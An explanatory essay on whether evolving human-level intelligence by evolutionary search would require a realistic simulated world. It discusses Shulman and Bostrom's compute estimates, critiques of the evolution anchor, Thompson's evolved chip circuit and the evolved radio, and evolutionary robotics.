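# Does evolving intelligence on a computer require a realistic simulated world?

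## How intelligence might be evolved on a computer, and where the environment comes in

In an evolutionary search, a computer program varies a population of candidate designs, keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats the cycle many times. Engineers have used such programs, also called genetic or evolutionary algorithms, for decades to design things such as antenna shapes and circuit layouts. Biological evolution works in a broadly similar way and produced human beings, so several philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a large enough evolutionary search could produce a machine with human-level intelligence.

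Evolving intelligence on a computer would take computing power both to run the simulated creatures' brains and to simulate the world in which they live and compete. People disagree about how realistic that world must be. Some think it has to resemble the real world, in the extreme case down to its atoms, because that is where intelligence gave enough of an advantage to evolve. Others think an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would produce intelligence sooner and with far less computation.

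### The steps of an evolutionary search

The program starts with a population of genomes. Each genome is a string of numbers from which the program can build a candidate. In a modest project, the numbers are the connection strengths of a small artificial neural network. In a more ambitious one, they encode rules for growing a brain, so a short genome can specify a large brain.

Each generation begins with variation, in which the program changes some of the numbers in the genomes at random and splices together parts of two parents. It then builds the creature that each new genome specifies and simulates its life. The creature's brain develops, takes in signals from its surroundings, acts on them and, if the design allows, learns from what happens. A fitness function scores that life by some measure, such as the food the creature gathered, the offspring it left or the puzzles it solved. In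 the last step, selection, the program discards the low scorers and breeds the next generation from the rest. Researchers can do all this without understanding how the winning brains work, but they have to supply the fitness function and a selection environment, which is the world or set of tasks in which the creatures act and earn their scores.

*What is superintelligence?* (Snyder-Beattie and Dewey, 2014) retells a story from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that shows how much the environment matters. Experimenters used an evolutionary search to solve a hardware design problem. The search turned a motherboard with no sensors into a makeshift radio receiver, which used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby personal computers. The experimenters had not planned for the radio waves, which happened to be in the room. The search could not have selected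 this design in a simulation of the circuit alone, because there would have been no signals to pick up.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that scoring typically takes more computation than any other part of the procedure. As a rough example, take a creature with a genome of 100 million letters and a brain of 100,000 neurons, about the number in a fruit fly. Copying and mutating the genome might take ten arithmetic operations per letter, or 10^9 in total. Running the brain at 1,000 operations per neuron per second takes 10^8 operations for every second of life, so a thirty-day life takes about 2.6 × 10^14, some 260,000 times as many as making the genome. Ranking the scores takes almost no computation. The program can't simply shorten the life, because the ability to learn helps a creature only later in life, and a test that ends early will not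 select for it.

### The argument from evolution

The argument that evolution gives grounds for confidence about machine intelligence goes back at least to *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976). Moravec observed that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid, since their common ancestor had only a primitive nerve net. He argued that if unguided evolution had produced intelligence more than once, engineers should expect to produce it too. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and which became easy once engines were powerful enough. A later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), adds the general principle that if nature has evolved something, designing its equal cannot be impossibly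 difficult.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) replied that the ideas then current in artificial intelligence might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. This is a serious objection to programming intelligence by hand on a bigger machine. It has less force against evolutionary search, where computation replaces many of the ideas that programmers would otherwise need. But it applies in part, because choosing the environment and fitness function still requires ideas.

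In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued from the premises that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could do so, people can probably do so before long. He supported both premises by adding that evolution worked mechanically and without miracles. He noted that critics could respond that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone ever to duplicate artificially. The demand for a realistic simulated world is similar to this objection about history. It places the difficulty in the environment that did the selecting, not in the mechanism of selection.

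There are really two arguments here, and Shulman and Bostrom pull them apart. On the first, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not too hard, and engineers may then solve it by whatever method they like. No simulated world need come into it. On the second, the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", people would get intelligence by running evolution again on a computer. In paraphrase it goes:

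1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. (The premise about computing power.) Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation that natural selection carried out in our evolutionary past, for any process that was non-hard.
4. Therefore, before long, people will be able to obtain by genetic algorithms some of the things that evolution produced, human-level intelligence among them.

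Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence, but whether it was "non-hard" is disputed. By "non-hard" Shulman and Bostrom mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and that evolution would follow it on most planets with life. The alternative is that evolution needed extraordinary luck and succeeds on, say, one living planet in 10^1000. We would observe the same thing in either case, since creatures able to ask the question always find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Human intelligence is therefore not straightforward evidence that evolving it was non-hard. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts this with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find bats and dolphins using it, so its existence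 is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. If intelligence was hard to evolve, an evolutionary search might have to simulate vast numbers of planets before one succeeded, and no choice of environment is likely to make that feasible. People who argue about environments therefore grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the evolution of intelligence was non-hard.

The remaining issue is computing power. The premise refers to matching natural selection's "cumulative optimization power". It is not obvious how to measure that, but Shulman and Bostrom chose to count neurons.

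### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

An attempt to evolve intelligence on a computer could leave out most of biology. About 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects, and the molecular machinery of the cell may have taken up a large share of all the selection that ever occurred on Earth. An engineer can skip that part, because computers run on electricity and don't need a metabolism. That leaves the evolution of nervous systems, which occupies less than the last billion years. This shortcut already makes a modest assumption about realism, namely that a search can do without cellular chemistry and lose nothing that bears on intelligence.

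The estimate is based mainly on insects. If each of the 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total would be 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans add very little, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 in total. The estimate is deliberately high. Most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons, and the calculation assumes that the population was as large as today's throughout the whole billion years.

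The next input is the computing power needed to simulate one neuron. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A very simple model neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1,200,000. A model that also divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin-Huxley, while a model that lumps neurons together into larger systems takes between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as the simple neuron.

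The last step is to run a billion years of evolution in one year, so the simulation must run 10^9 times faster than real time. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that rate requires 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the computing speed needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying the required speed by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
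|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons lumped into larger systems | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron | 1,200,000 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron in many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34, the figure for the least computationally demanding model they mention. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second. Perhaps they subtracted the same three orders of magnitude twice. Over the one-year run, the published range comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The corrected range starts at 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to the "evolution anchor" of about 10^41 FLOP, Ajeya Cotra's 2020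 estimate for all animal brains over evolution.

The slip affects one of their conclusions. They compare the range with the Japanese K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 FLOP/s, and say that even a century of continued growth would not be enough to reach it. Computers were then gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, so a century would add about fifteen orders of magnitude and bring a machine like K to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would very nearly reach the printed lower end of the range. Their claim holds comfortably only with the corrected figure of 10^34, which would take another twenty years to reach.

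Other calculations give similar results. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey use the same number of neurons at 10^6 operations per second and report needing about 10^39 operations per second. The exact product is 10^40, and the difference comes from rounding down the number of seconds in a year.

The amount of computation needed per neuron is by far the least certain input. The standard comparison of neuron models is Izhikevich (2004), *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, and a blog post on his own model, *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, lists 5 operations for the simplest kind of neuron, 13 for Izhikevich's and 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. If these are operations per millisecond of simulated time, the last figure matches the 1.2 million per second that Shulman and Bostrom use. But in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long found that the Izhikevich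 and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons need about the same amount of computation when each is simulated with time steps short enough for accurate results, so the choice of time step can eliminate a difference of two orders of magnitude.

Dividing estimates for the whole human brain by its number of neurons gives a wider range of figures per neuron. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, or 10^4 per neuron. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which gives 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for detailed electrophysiology and 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cell's metabolism, or between 10^7 and 10^14 per neuron. Human neurons have an unusually large number of connections, so these per-neuron figures probably overstate the computation needed for an insect's. Experiments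 may eventually narrow the range. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could arrive within the decade. These would show how much detail a fly's behaviour depends on, although an evolved creature need not have the same kind of neurons as a fly.

Shulman and Bostrom expect a designed search to need far less than natural selection did, because it can avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies, but they don't claim to know how much less.

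### Bodies and surroundings

All the figures so far cover only nervous systems. They leave out the bodies that the 10^25 neurons would control and the environment they would sense. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this omission in a short passage after the estimate, which is where the dispute over realism starts.

They first suggest that the omission may not matter much. A good fitness function could plausibly test a creature's competence in far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain over a natural lifespan, and AI programs already develop in very abstract environments, such as symbolic mathematics for theorem-provers or simple game tournaments for agents. They then imagine a sceptic who insists that an abstract environment would be inadequate for evolving general intelligence, and that the virtual world would have to closely resemble the one in which our ancestors evolved.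 Evolution already had a physically realistic world, whereas a programmer would have to use computing power to simulate one. If the sceptic insisted on complete microphysical accuracy, the computation required would be, in their words, "utterly infeasible".

They answer that such pessimism is probably unfounded. They think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. They find it more plausible that an environment quite unlike our ancestors' would be more efficient, if its designers made it favor the kind of intelligence they wanted, such as abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, rather than very fast instincts or a finely tuned visual system.

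This is reasonable, but it is a judgement of plausibility, and they offer no experiment to support it. They are also responding to a stronger claim than the sceptic needs to make. The sceptic can agree that the best environment is not the most lifelike one possible and still think that it must be much more lifelike than a game tournament. They do not specify how lifelike it must be, on the range from a set of puzzles to a perfect copy of the Earth.

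In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom reject the idea of using robots in the real world to avoid simulating an environment, mainly because it would be too slow. Their estimate depends on running life a billion times faster than it happens, and real physical processes can't be sped up. With robots of ordinary size moving in real time, repeating the important developments might take millions of years. It would also be difficult to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

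### Levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulated environment reproduces the real one. The highest level is microphysical fidelity, where the computer tracks matter atom by atom or in even finer detail, so a simulated pond is a collection of moving water molecules. At the next level down, the simulation tracks molecules and cells in bulk. It might record how much sugar each cell of a leaf contains, but not where each sugar molecule is. Rigid-body physics is less detailed still and simulates mechanics without chemistry. A creature is then a set of jointed blocks with weight and friction. It can fall over, push a boulder or throw a stone, but it can't digest food because that requires chemistry.

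A game engine simulates only as much mechanics as it needs to make a world look and behave sensibly, and handles the rest with rules. Wood burns, for example, because a rule turns wood near fire to ash after ten seconds. A grid world also simplifies space, so the creature moves from square to square on a board where some squares hold food and others a predator. The least realistic environment has no space at all and consists of graded symbolic tasks, which might begin with continuing a series of numbers and end with proving theorems.

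This scale measures physical accuracy, not richness. A game engine with markets, weather and rival tribes may give a creature many more opportunities to think than an exact simulation of a bare rock. A world has functional fidelity if it reproduces the features of the real world that affect which candidates succeed, and so what the search selects, whatever else it leaves out. A moderate sceptic could accept that as enough. A purpose-built environment is designed to reward a chosen ability, without any attempt to copy even those features.

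Chalmers, writing about how to keep an artificial intelligence safely inside a virtual world, noted a fact about such worlds that bears directly on cost. Simulating something akin to an entire physical world, brains included, would be an enormous burden. It is far cheaper to give the world a simple physics and to run the minds of its inhabitants as a separate process, as virtual worlds often do. The creatures would then find no brains when they looked inside their own heads, and Chalmers thought that they would probably become dualists. For present purposes the important consequence is that a programmer can set the detail of the minds and the detail of the world independently, and can account for them separately:

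total = N × T × (a + e/k)

Here N is the number of lives the search evaluates, and T is the length of each life in simulated seconds. The computation needed to run one creature's brain for one second is a. The computation needed to run one world for one second is e, and k is the number of creatures that share that world. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is the special case where e is zero.

Suppose the creatures have the fly-sized brains of the earlier example, so that a is 10^8 FLOP/s, and simulating their world takes 10^12 FLOP/s. If a hundred creatures share each world, the environment adds 10^10 FLOP/s per creature, and the search needs about a hundred times as much compute as the brains alone. If a million share each world, the environment adds 10^6 FLOP/s per creature, or one per cent of what each brain needs. A world with room for a million creatures usually takes more compute than one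 with room for a hundred, so e tends to grow with k, but sharing still spreads the compute needed for realism over more creatures. As long as e/k stays below a, realism can at most double the total compute.

Abstract environments mainly reduce e, and short tests reduce T, but neither guarantees that N will stay the same. If a world that takes little compute to simulate gives clever creatures little advantage over stupid ones, the search will need more lives to reach the same level of intelligence, and may never reach it.

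It therefore helps to separate two questions that the literature tends to treat as one. The first is whether realism is necessary, meaning that below some level of it no number of simulated lives would produce general intelligence. The second is which level of realism needs the least total computation to produce creatures that pass the same final test. Answering no to the first question does not settle the second. Graded puzzles might be sufficient, for example, but still need more computation overall than a world with real mechanics, if that world took a thousand times as much computation per creature and needed a hundred-thousandth as many lives. Shulman and Bostrom's sceptic calls abstract environments inadequate, which is a claim about necessity. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an artificial environment would be more efficient, which is a claim about computation, and this answers the sceptic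 only if such an environment can produce general intelligence.

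## The case for a faithful simulated world

Shulman and Bostrom's sceptic is hypothetical. Real people who doubt that abstract environments are enough differ widely on how much realism is needed, and an argument for one version of the view may lend little support to another.

### Strict, moderate and weak versions

In the strict version of this case, a search will not produce general intelligence unless the simulation is faithful down to microphysics. In the moderate version, functional fidelity is enough, but it requires rich physics, bodies, an ecology and other creatures. In the weak version, the world only has to be complex enough, and the complexity can come from physics, rivals or rules the programmer made up.

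The strict version seems to have no outright defender. Shulman and Bostrom mention it as a limiting case. Meandering Moose's blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* comes fairly close. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise its reasoning in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, their 2023 review of criticisms of Cotra's estimate. Because evolution works by changing DNA, the argument goes, a full count of its computation should go down to the molecules of every organism and its surroundings, which the post puts at roughly 10^60 FLOP. But Meandering Moose was looking for a safe upper bound, and allowed that the right level of detail might be cells or quantum mechanics. An upper bound is an amount of computation that would be enough, so it doesn't show that nothing less would do, which is what a strict sceptic has to show.

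The moderate version has supporters. Jennifer Lin, in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), asks for an environment that mimics the Earth's over the course of evolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence, but objects that Cotra's figure leaves out the environment. He suggests finding the least fine-grained world in which natural selection would be expected to produce intelligent life, then estimating how much computation it would take to simulate. His proposal is neutral between the moderate and weak versions, since that world might be a simulated planet or something closer to a video game.

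Ahuja and Schmidt tried to carry out the first half of this proposal and gave up after about fifteen hours. They had trouble because shrinking the world and its population meant guessing what evolution might have got by with, rather than estimating what it had needed. They considered limiting the detail to what humans, or the human ancestor with the sharpest senses, could perceive. But they saw that this would leave out organisms such as microbes, which strongly influenced human evolution although no ancestor could see them. This is a good objection to using the senses as a guide, but it doesn't show that a simulation needs microbes. A rule that gives crowded creatures a certain chance of falling ill each week might have much the same effect on which of them survive.

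The strict version does have the advantage of requiring no judgement about which details matter, because it includes them all. Anyone who holds the moderate version has to say how much detail is enough, and so far nobody has given a principled answer.

### What a rerun of evolution would need

Lin starts from the fact that the evolution anchor counts only the computation done by brains. As Ahuja and Schmidt report it, she thinks a rerun of evolution would need at least three more things: the complex environment already mentioned, a search space of architectures (a set of possible brain designs broad enough to cover those that evolution explored), and a way to couple those designs to the environment so that selection can act on them. The third means simulating the relevant parts of bodies, such as sense organs and limbs.

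Some kind of body is necessary, because a brain that can't sense or do anything can't do better or worse than another. How complex the body must be depends on the world. In a grid world, a body might just be the ability to see the neighbouring squares and move to one of them.

The program's search space must also include a suitable brain, because even a perfect copy of the Earth cannot select one that the program cannot generate. Lin points out that the brain's network seems to have a much more complicated layout than the AI systems of 2020, that its state changes by more complicated rules, and that its wiring changes during life. People disagree widely about how likely the search is to leave out such a brain. A reader who replied to Lin's review took her to give about a 50 per cent chance that the brain has a special architecture that the search would miss, and thought even 5 per cent was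 generous.

That leaves the environment. Lin doesn't regard building it as a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality, but she thinks running it could take up a significant fraction of the total computation. This doesn't imply that a less realistic world would fail. Ahuja and Schmidt think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but note that it doesn't specify how large or detailed the world should be, or how long it should run.

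They also distinguish between what evolution took and what people would need to reach the same result by an evolution-like method with modern tools, a distinction most critics of the anchor overlook. Lin lists requirements for rerunning evolution, but someone who wants to evolve intelligence need not rerun it and may be able to use a different method.

A sceptic has a good answer to this, and it may be the best argument for fidelity. We expect an evolutionary search to work because evolution worked once, on Earth. The less the simulated world resembles Earth, the less that success is evidence about the search. Someone who replaces forests and rivals with number puzzles needs some other reason to think that the puzzles will work. This puts some burden of proof on the designers of artificial environments, but it does not show that realism is necessary, since a method can work without a precedent.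 It also does not favour the strict version in particular. Everyone in this debate who leaves out the chemistry of the cell has already departed from the precedent, because they think the chemistry probably had little to do with intelligence, and similar judgements are possible about the environment.

### Consequences that take years

Running a creature's brain tells the programmer what the creature does. It doesn't reveal whether doing it was a good idea. A jay that hides acorns in autumn gains nothing until winter, and whether it gains then depends on the frost, the squirrels and what the other jays have been up to. In nature the physical world works all this out, and selection simply acts on the result. In a simulation the program has to do it. This suggests the following argument:

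1. General intelligence includes the ability to plan for consequences that take years or decades to arrive.
2. Natural selection could favour this ability because the real world delivers late consequences as reliably as early ones.
3. A set of short tests delivers only early consequences, and creatures can often pass such tests by tricks that are useless elsewhere.
4. So a search that relies on short tests will produce creatures that are good at the tests and lack general intelligence.

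The third premise is plausible. If every maze in a test has its exit on the left, a creature that always turns left will beat one that is slowly learning to navigate mazes, so the search will select for always turning left.

But the argument applies to short, repetitive tests, and a test can be long and varied without being realistic. A world with very simple physics can still contain a food store that rots in its third year, or a neighbour who remembers an old theft. In the cost formula given earlier, a longer delay increases T, the length of each life, and so the computation used for brains, but it doesn't increase e, the computation needed for each second of the world. Varied tests also solve the problem of the left-turners, because a program can generate a new maze for every trial.

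The charge in the third premise also applies to natural selection. It selects for survival and reproduction, and beetles do very well at both without reasoning. A realistic world guarantees that late consequences exist, but not that intelligence takes fewer resources than other ways of coping with them.

Much of what happens in the real world is irrelevant to evolving intelligence. The inside of a rock, for example, hardly changes from year to year and is much like the inside of any other rock, so a program could calculate it once and reuse the result, or skip it. But the programmer must know in advance which parts are safe to skip. Two electronics experiments show how badly a designer can misjudge this.

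### Physical effects that nobody planned for

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first attempt to evolve the configuration of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. Thompson tested every candidate circuit on the actual chip. He used a 10-by-10 corner of its cells, and a genome of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which of its neighbours it took input from.

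The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. This is usually easy because a designer can time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the period of the waves, and many people thought the task was impossible.

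Each generation had fifty circuits. The computer loaded them onto the chip one at a time, played each one ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. In the first generation, the top-scoring circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, its behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100.

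Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones the finished circuit needed, and found that it needed only 32 of the 100. Some of the 32 had no path of connections to the output, but freezing them still made the circuit work less well. He suggested that they were affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A simulation that treated the cells as logic gates would have left out both effects.

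The circuit was also closely tied to the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which the population had evolved, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

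The makeshift radio that Bostrom wrote about comes from a later experiment, which Bird and Layzell describe in detail in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*. Layzell linked ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, without the capacitor that normally sets the frequency. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

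Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits, the makeshift radios, scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified signals that happened to hold steady for the two milliseconds during which the test sampled the output, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that a receiver needs.

Even the real oscillators were oddly dependent on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. When the experimenters simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulations did not oscillate.

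Bird and Layzell concluded that simulating the evolution of new senses is "practically impossible". Anyone who simulates a creature has to specify how each stimulus affects its sensors, and can include only the stimuli that seem relevant, because otherwise the simulation becomes intractable. But a new sense develops when a creature starts to use a stimulus that nobody thought to include. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor, made by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths of strongest current, and gave the dish more current whenever it responded as he wanted. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although he had put nothing resembling a microphone in it.

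Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, compare the basic elements of a system to letters. In a simulation, evolution can spell new words with the letters the programmer supplied, but a physical system like Pask's can also add new letters.

None of these researchers argues that intelligence requires microphysical fidelity. Still, their results are the best material available to someone who wants to argue for it, and the argument would go like this:

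1. Evolution makes use of physical effects that designers do not think of.
2. Some of these effects were essential to the evolution of intelligence.
3. Programmers cannot tell in advance which ones.
4. So they must simulate them all.

The experiments establish the first premise and lend some support to the third, but they don't support the second. Selection keeps whatever scores well, so a search on a real chip will pick up stray electromagnetic effects whether or not the task requires them. Thompson's task clearly didn't require them. He says it would have been trivial with a clock or some timing components, so the search was using stray effects as a substitute for an ordinary part he had withheld. The experiment doesn't rule out that a search in a world with quite different physics would find other substitutes, much as simulated creatures exploit errors in their simulators.

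In Layzell's earlier work, some circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope that was measuring them, which gave the current a path to ground, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. The circuit worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a simple resistance. This is functional fidelity on a very small scale, since a single number was enough to reproduce the effect once somebody knew that the oscilloscope mattered. But the simulated oscillators that failed show that it can be hard to discover what a simulation has left out.

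Bird and colleagues count the cerebral cortex, alongside colour vision and flight, among the new letters that evolution added to its alphabet, so they might say that intelligence itself depended on a new letter. But the cortex consists of neurons, and an evolutionary search of the kind that Shulman and Bostrom describe starts with neurons. If their model neurons lack some property of real neurons that the cortex depends on, the remedy is a more detailed neuron, not a more detailed environment, and their range of estimates already covers several levels of neural detail. Humans also have much the same senses as other apes. The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose views Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that all the capabilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last ten million years. If so, the decisive steps rearranged existing parts, which simulated evolution can do.

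### Complexity and the world as its own model

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the weak version its best-known theoretical support in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). His environmental complexity thesis is that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. By complexity he means heterogeneity, or the variety of conditions the environment can be in. If nothing varied, a creature could get by with one fixed behaviour and would not need a brain.

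It is tempting to infer that a more detailed world will always select for more intelligence, but a small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose each season is either wet or dry, and a creature succeeds if it prepares for the right one. Wet seasons are the more common, with probability p. A creature that always prepares for rain succeeds with probability p. A cleverer creature watches the clouds, which predict the season correctly with probability r, but running its larger brain reduces its chance of success by c. The cleverer creature does better only if

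r − c > p

Suppose 70 per cent of seasons are wet, and a clever creature can use the clouds to predict the season correctly 90 per cent of the time, but its brain lowers its success rate by 10 percentage points. It then succeeds 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a creature that always assumes a wet season. The clever creature would do worse than the other if 95 per cent of seasons were wet, or if predictions from the clouds were correct only 75 per cent of the time. Simulating the clouds molecule by molecule would not change the result unless it altered one of these three numbers.

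The example also reveals a weakness in the weak version, because not every source of complexity will do. A world of random noise is highly varied but gives a creature nothing to learn. Intelligence is useful when the world varies and also has regularities that help predict the variation. The moderate sceptic has a reasonable case here, because real physics supplies many regularities that fit together. A stone can serve as a hammer, a missile, a doorstop or part of a wall, and nobody had to list these uses beforehand. In a world made of rules, a programmer may have to write a rule for each use, and the sceptic can fairly say that such a world is likely to run out of things to discover. But rigid-body physics is enough for all these uses of the stone, so the argument supports simulating decent mechanics but not atoms.

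People sometimes argue for realism by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". Robots of the time typically built a detailed internal description of their surroundings and planned their actions from it. Brooks thought they would do better to look at the world again whenever they needed to know something, since the world is always up to date and complete. This is advice about how a robot should get information, and a creature in a simulation can follow it too, by looking at the simulated world.

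Brooks also observed, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), that evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement in a changing environment than it later took to get from there to language and reasoning. He inferred that perception and movement are the hard part, and that reasoning comes fairly easily once they are in place. He therefore urged researchers to test complete robots in the real world, warning that in simplified worlds they can fool themselves about what their systems can do. If he was right, an environment that rewards only abstract reasoning omits most of what made reasoning possible. However, how long evolution took to produce something is weak evidence of how hard it is. Natural selection has no goal, and reasoning may have evolved late because few animals had any use for it. Even if our ancestors had to master movement before they could reason, a machine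 might not have to.

### Giving simulated creatures robot bodies

Brooks's recommendation leads back to the idea of connecting simulated brains to real robots, which removes the need to simulate a world. The creatures' environment would have perfect microphysical fidelity, and e would fall to zero.

Shulman and Bostrom's answer, that this might take millions of years, depends on generations having to follow one another. In Thompson's experiment, testing fifty circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes fourteen and a half days, and the whole experiment took him two to three weeks. If the circuits were robots that each needed a thirty-day life to show what they can learn, 5,000 generations would take about 410 years, even if every robot in a generation lived at the same time. A million generations would take more than 80,000 years, or a million years if the robots needed a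 year to mature. Building more robots would allow a larger population but wouldn't shorten the time each generation takes.

Experiments with physical robots have been on a much smaller scale. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, reviews an experiment by John Long and colleagues on why fish evolved backbones. Three swimming robots competed to reach a light in a water tank. The genome specified just two properties of the tail, and the team made each generation's tails by hand from gelatine. In another experiment, ten small robots pushed tokens to a nest, and groups of genetically related robots evolved to help one another at their own expense. Winfield considers such work valuable for testing particular hypotheses but sees "serious limitations" in using it to study the deeper questions of evolution. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, in *Evolved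 Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, continued Thompson's line of research by evolving analogue circuits to control a physical robot, which is impressive engineering but a long way from general intelligence. Most researchers who evolve robot controllers test them in simulation instead because, as Bird and colleagues explain, the process can take days or weeks and physical robots usually need constant supervision.

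Very small or fast devices might partly avoid the problem of time. Thompson pointed out that circuits for high-speed tasks could be tested, and so evolve, much faster than his did. But a test that lasts a microsecond includes no predators, toolmaking or neighbours to outwit, which are what a moderate sceptic wanted from the real world.

A robot may also experience little of the real world. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that having a body isn't enough to be embodied in the sense that matters, because a machine's makers fix what it can perceive and how it can act, which rigidly limits the phenomena it encounters. The standard version of the Khepera, a small research robot that Bird and colleagues describe, has sixteen sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings, and two wheels with 81 speed settings each. At any moment, its controller therefore receives only 160 bits of information about the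 room. A simulation that reproduced those bits from one moment to the next, along with the collisions and flat batteries that end a robot's run, would select the same controllers as the real room.

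## The case for a purpose-built selection environment

Shulman and Bostrom think an exact copy of nature would be a poor place to evolve intelligence, even for someone with enough computing power to run it, mainly because intelligence was only a by-product of natural selection. They list several resulting inefficiencies that they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily. They give remedies for only some of these, but the other remedies are not hard to supply.

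### Where natural selection is inefficient

Much of natural selection has nothing to do with brains. Parasites and their hosts' immune systems, for example, continually evolve against each other, which biologists call a Red Queen's race. If a clever animal dies of a fever and a stupid one with a better immune system survives, selection has improved immunity but reduced intelligence, and the computation used to simulate the clever animal's brain is wasted. An engineer would leave out infection and metabolism, so that only behaviour affects a creature's score. This removes the need to simulate cells. It also reduces N, the number of lives in the earlier formula, because each creature's score is then better evidence of how good its brain is.

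A better brain may also use more energy and take longer to mature, which can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In the earlier example of wet and dry seasons, a creature that read the clouds with 75 per cent accuracy lost to one that always prepared for rain, because its brain used more energy. If the engineer gives every creature as much energy as its brain needs, selection favours the clever one, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time against the other's 70. The engineer can't ignore brain size altogether, since a larger brain takes more computation to run, but can base the penalty for size on the available computing power instead of the food supply.

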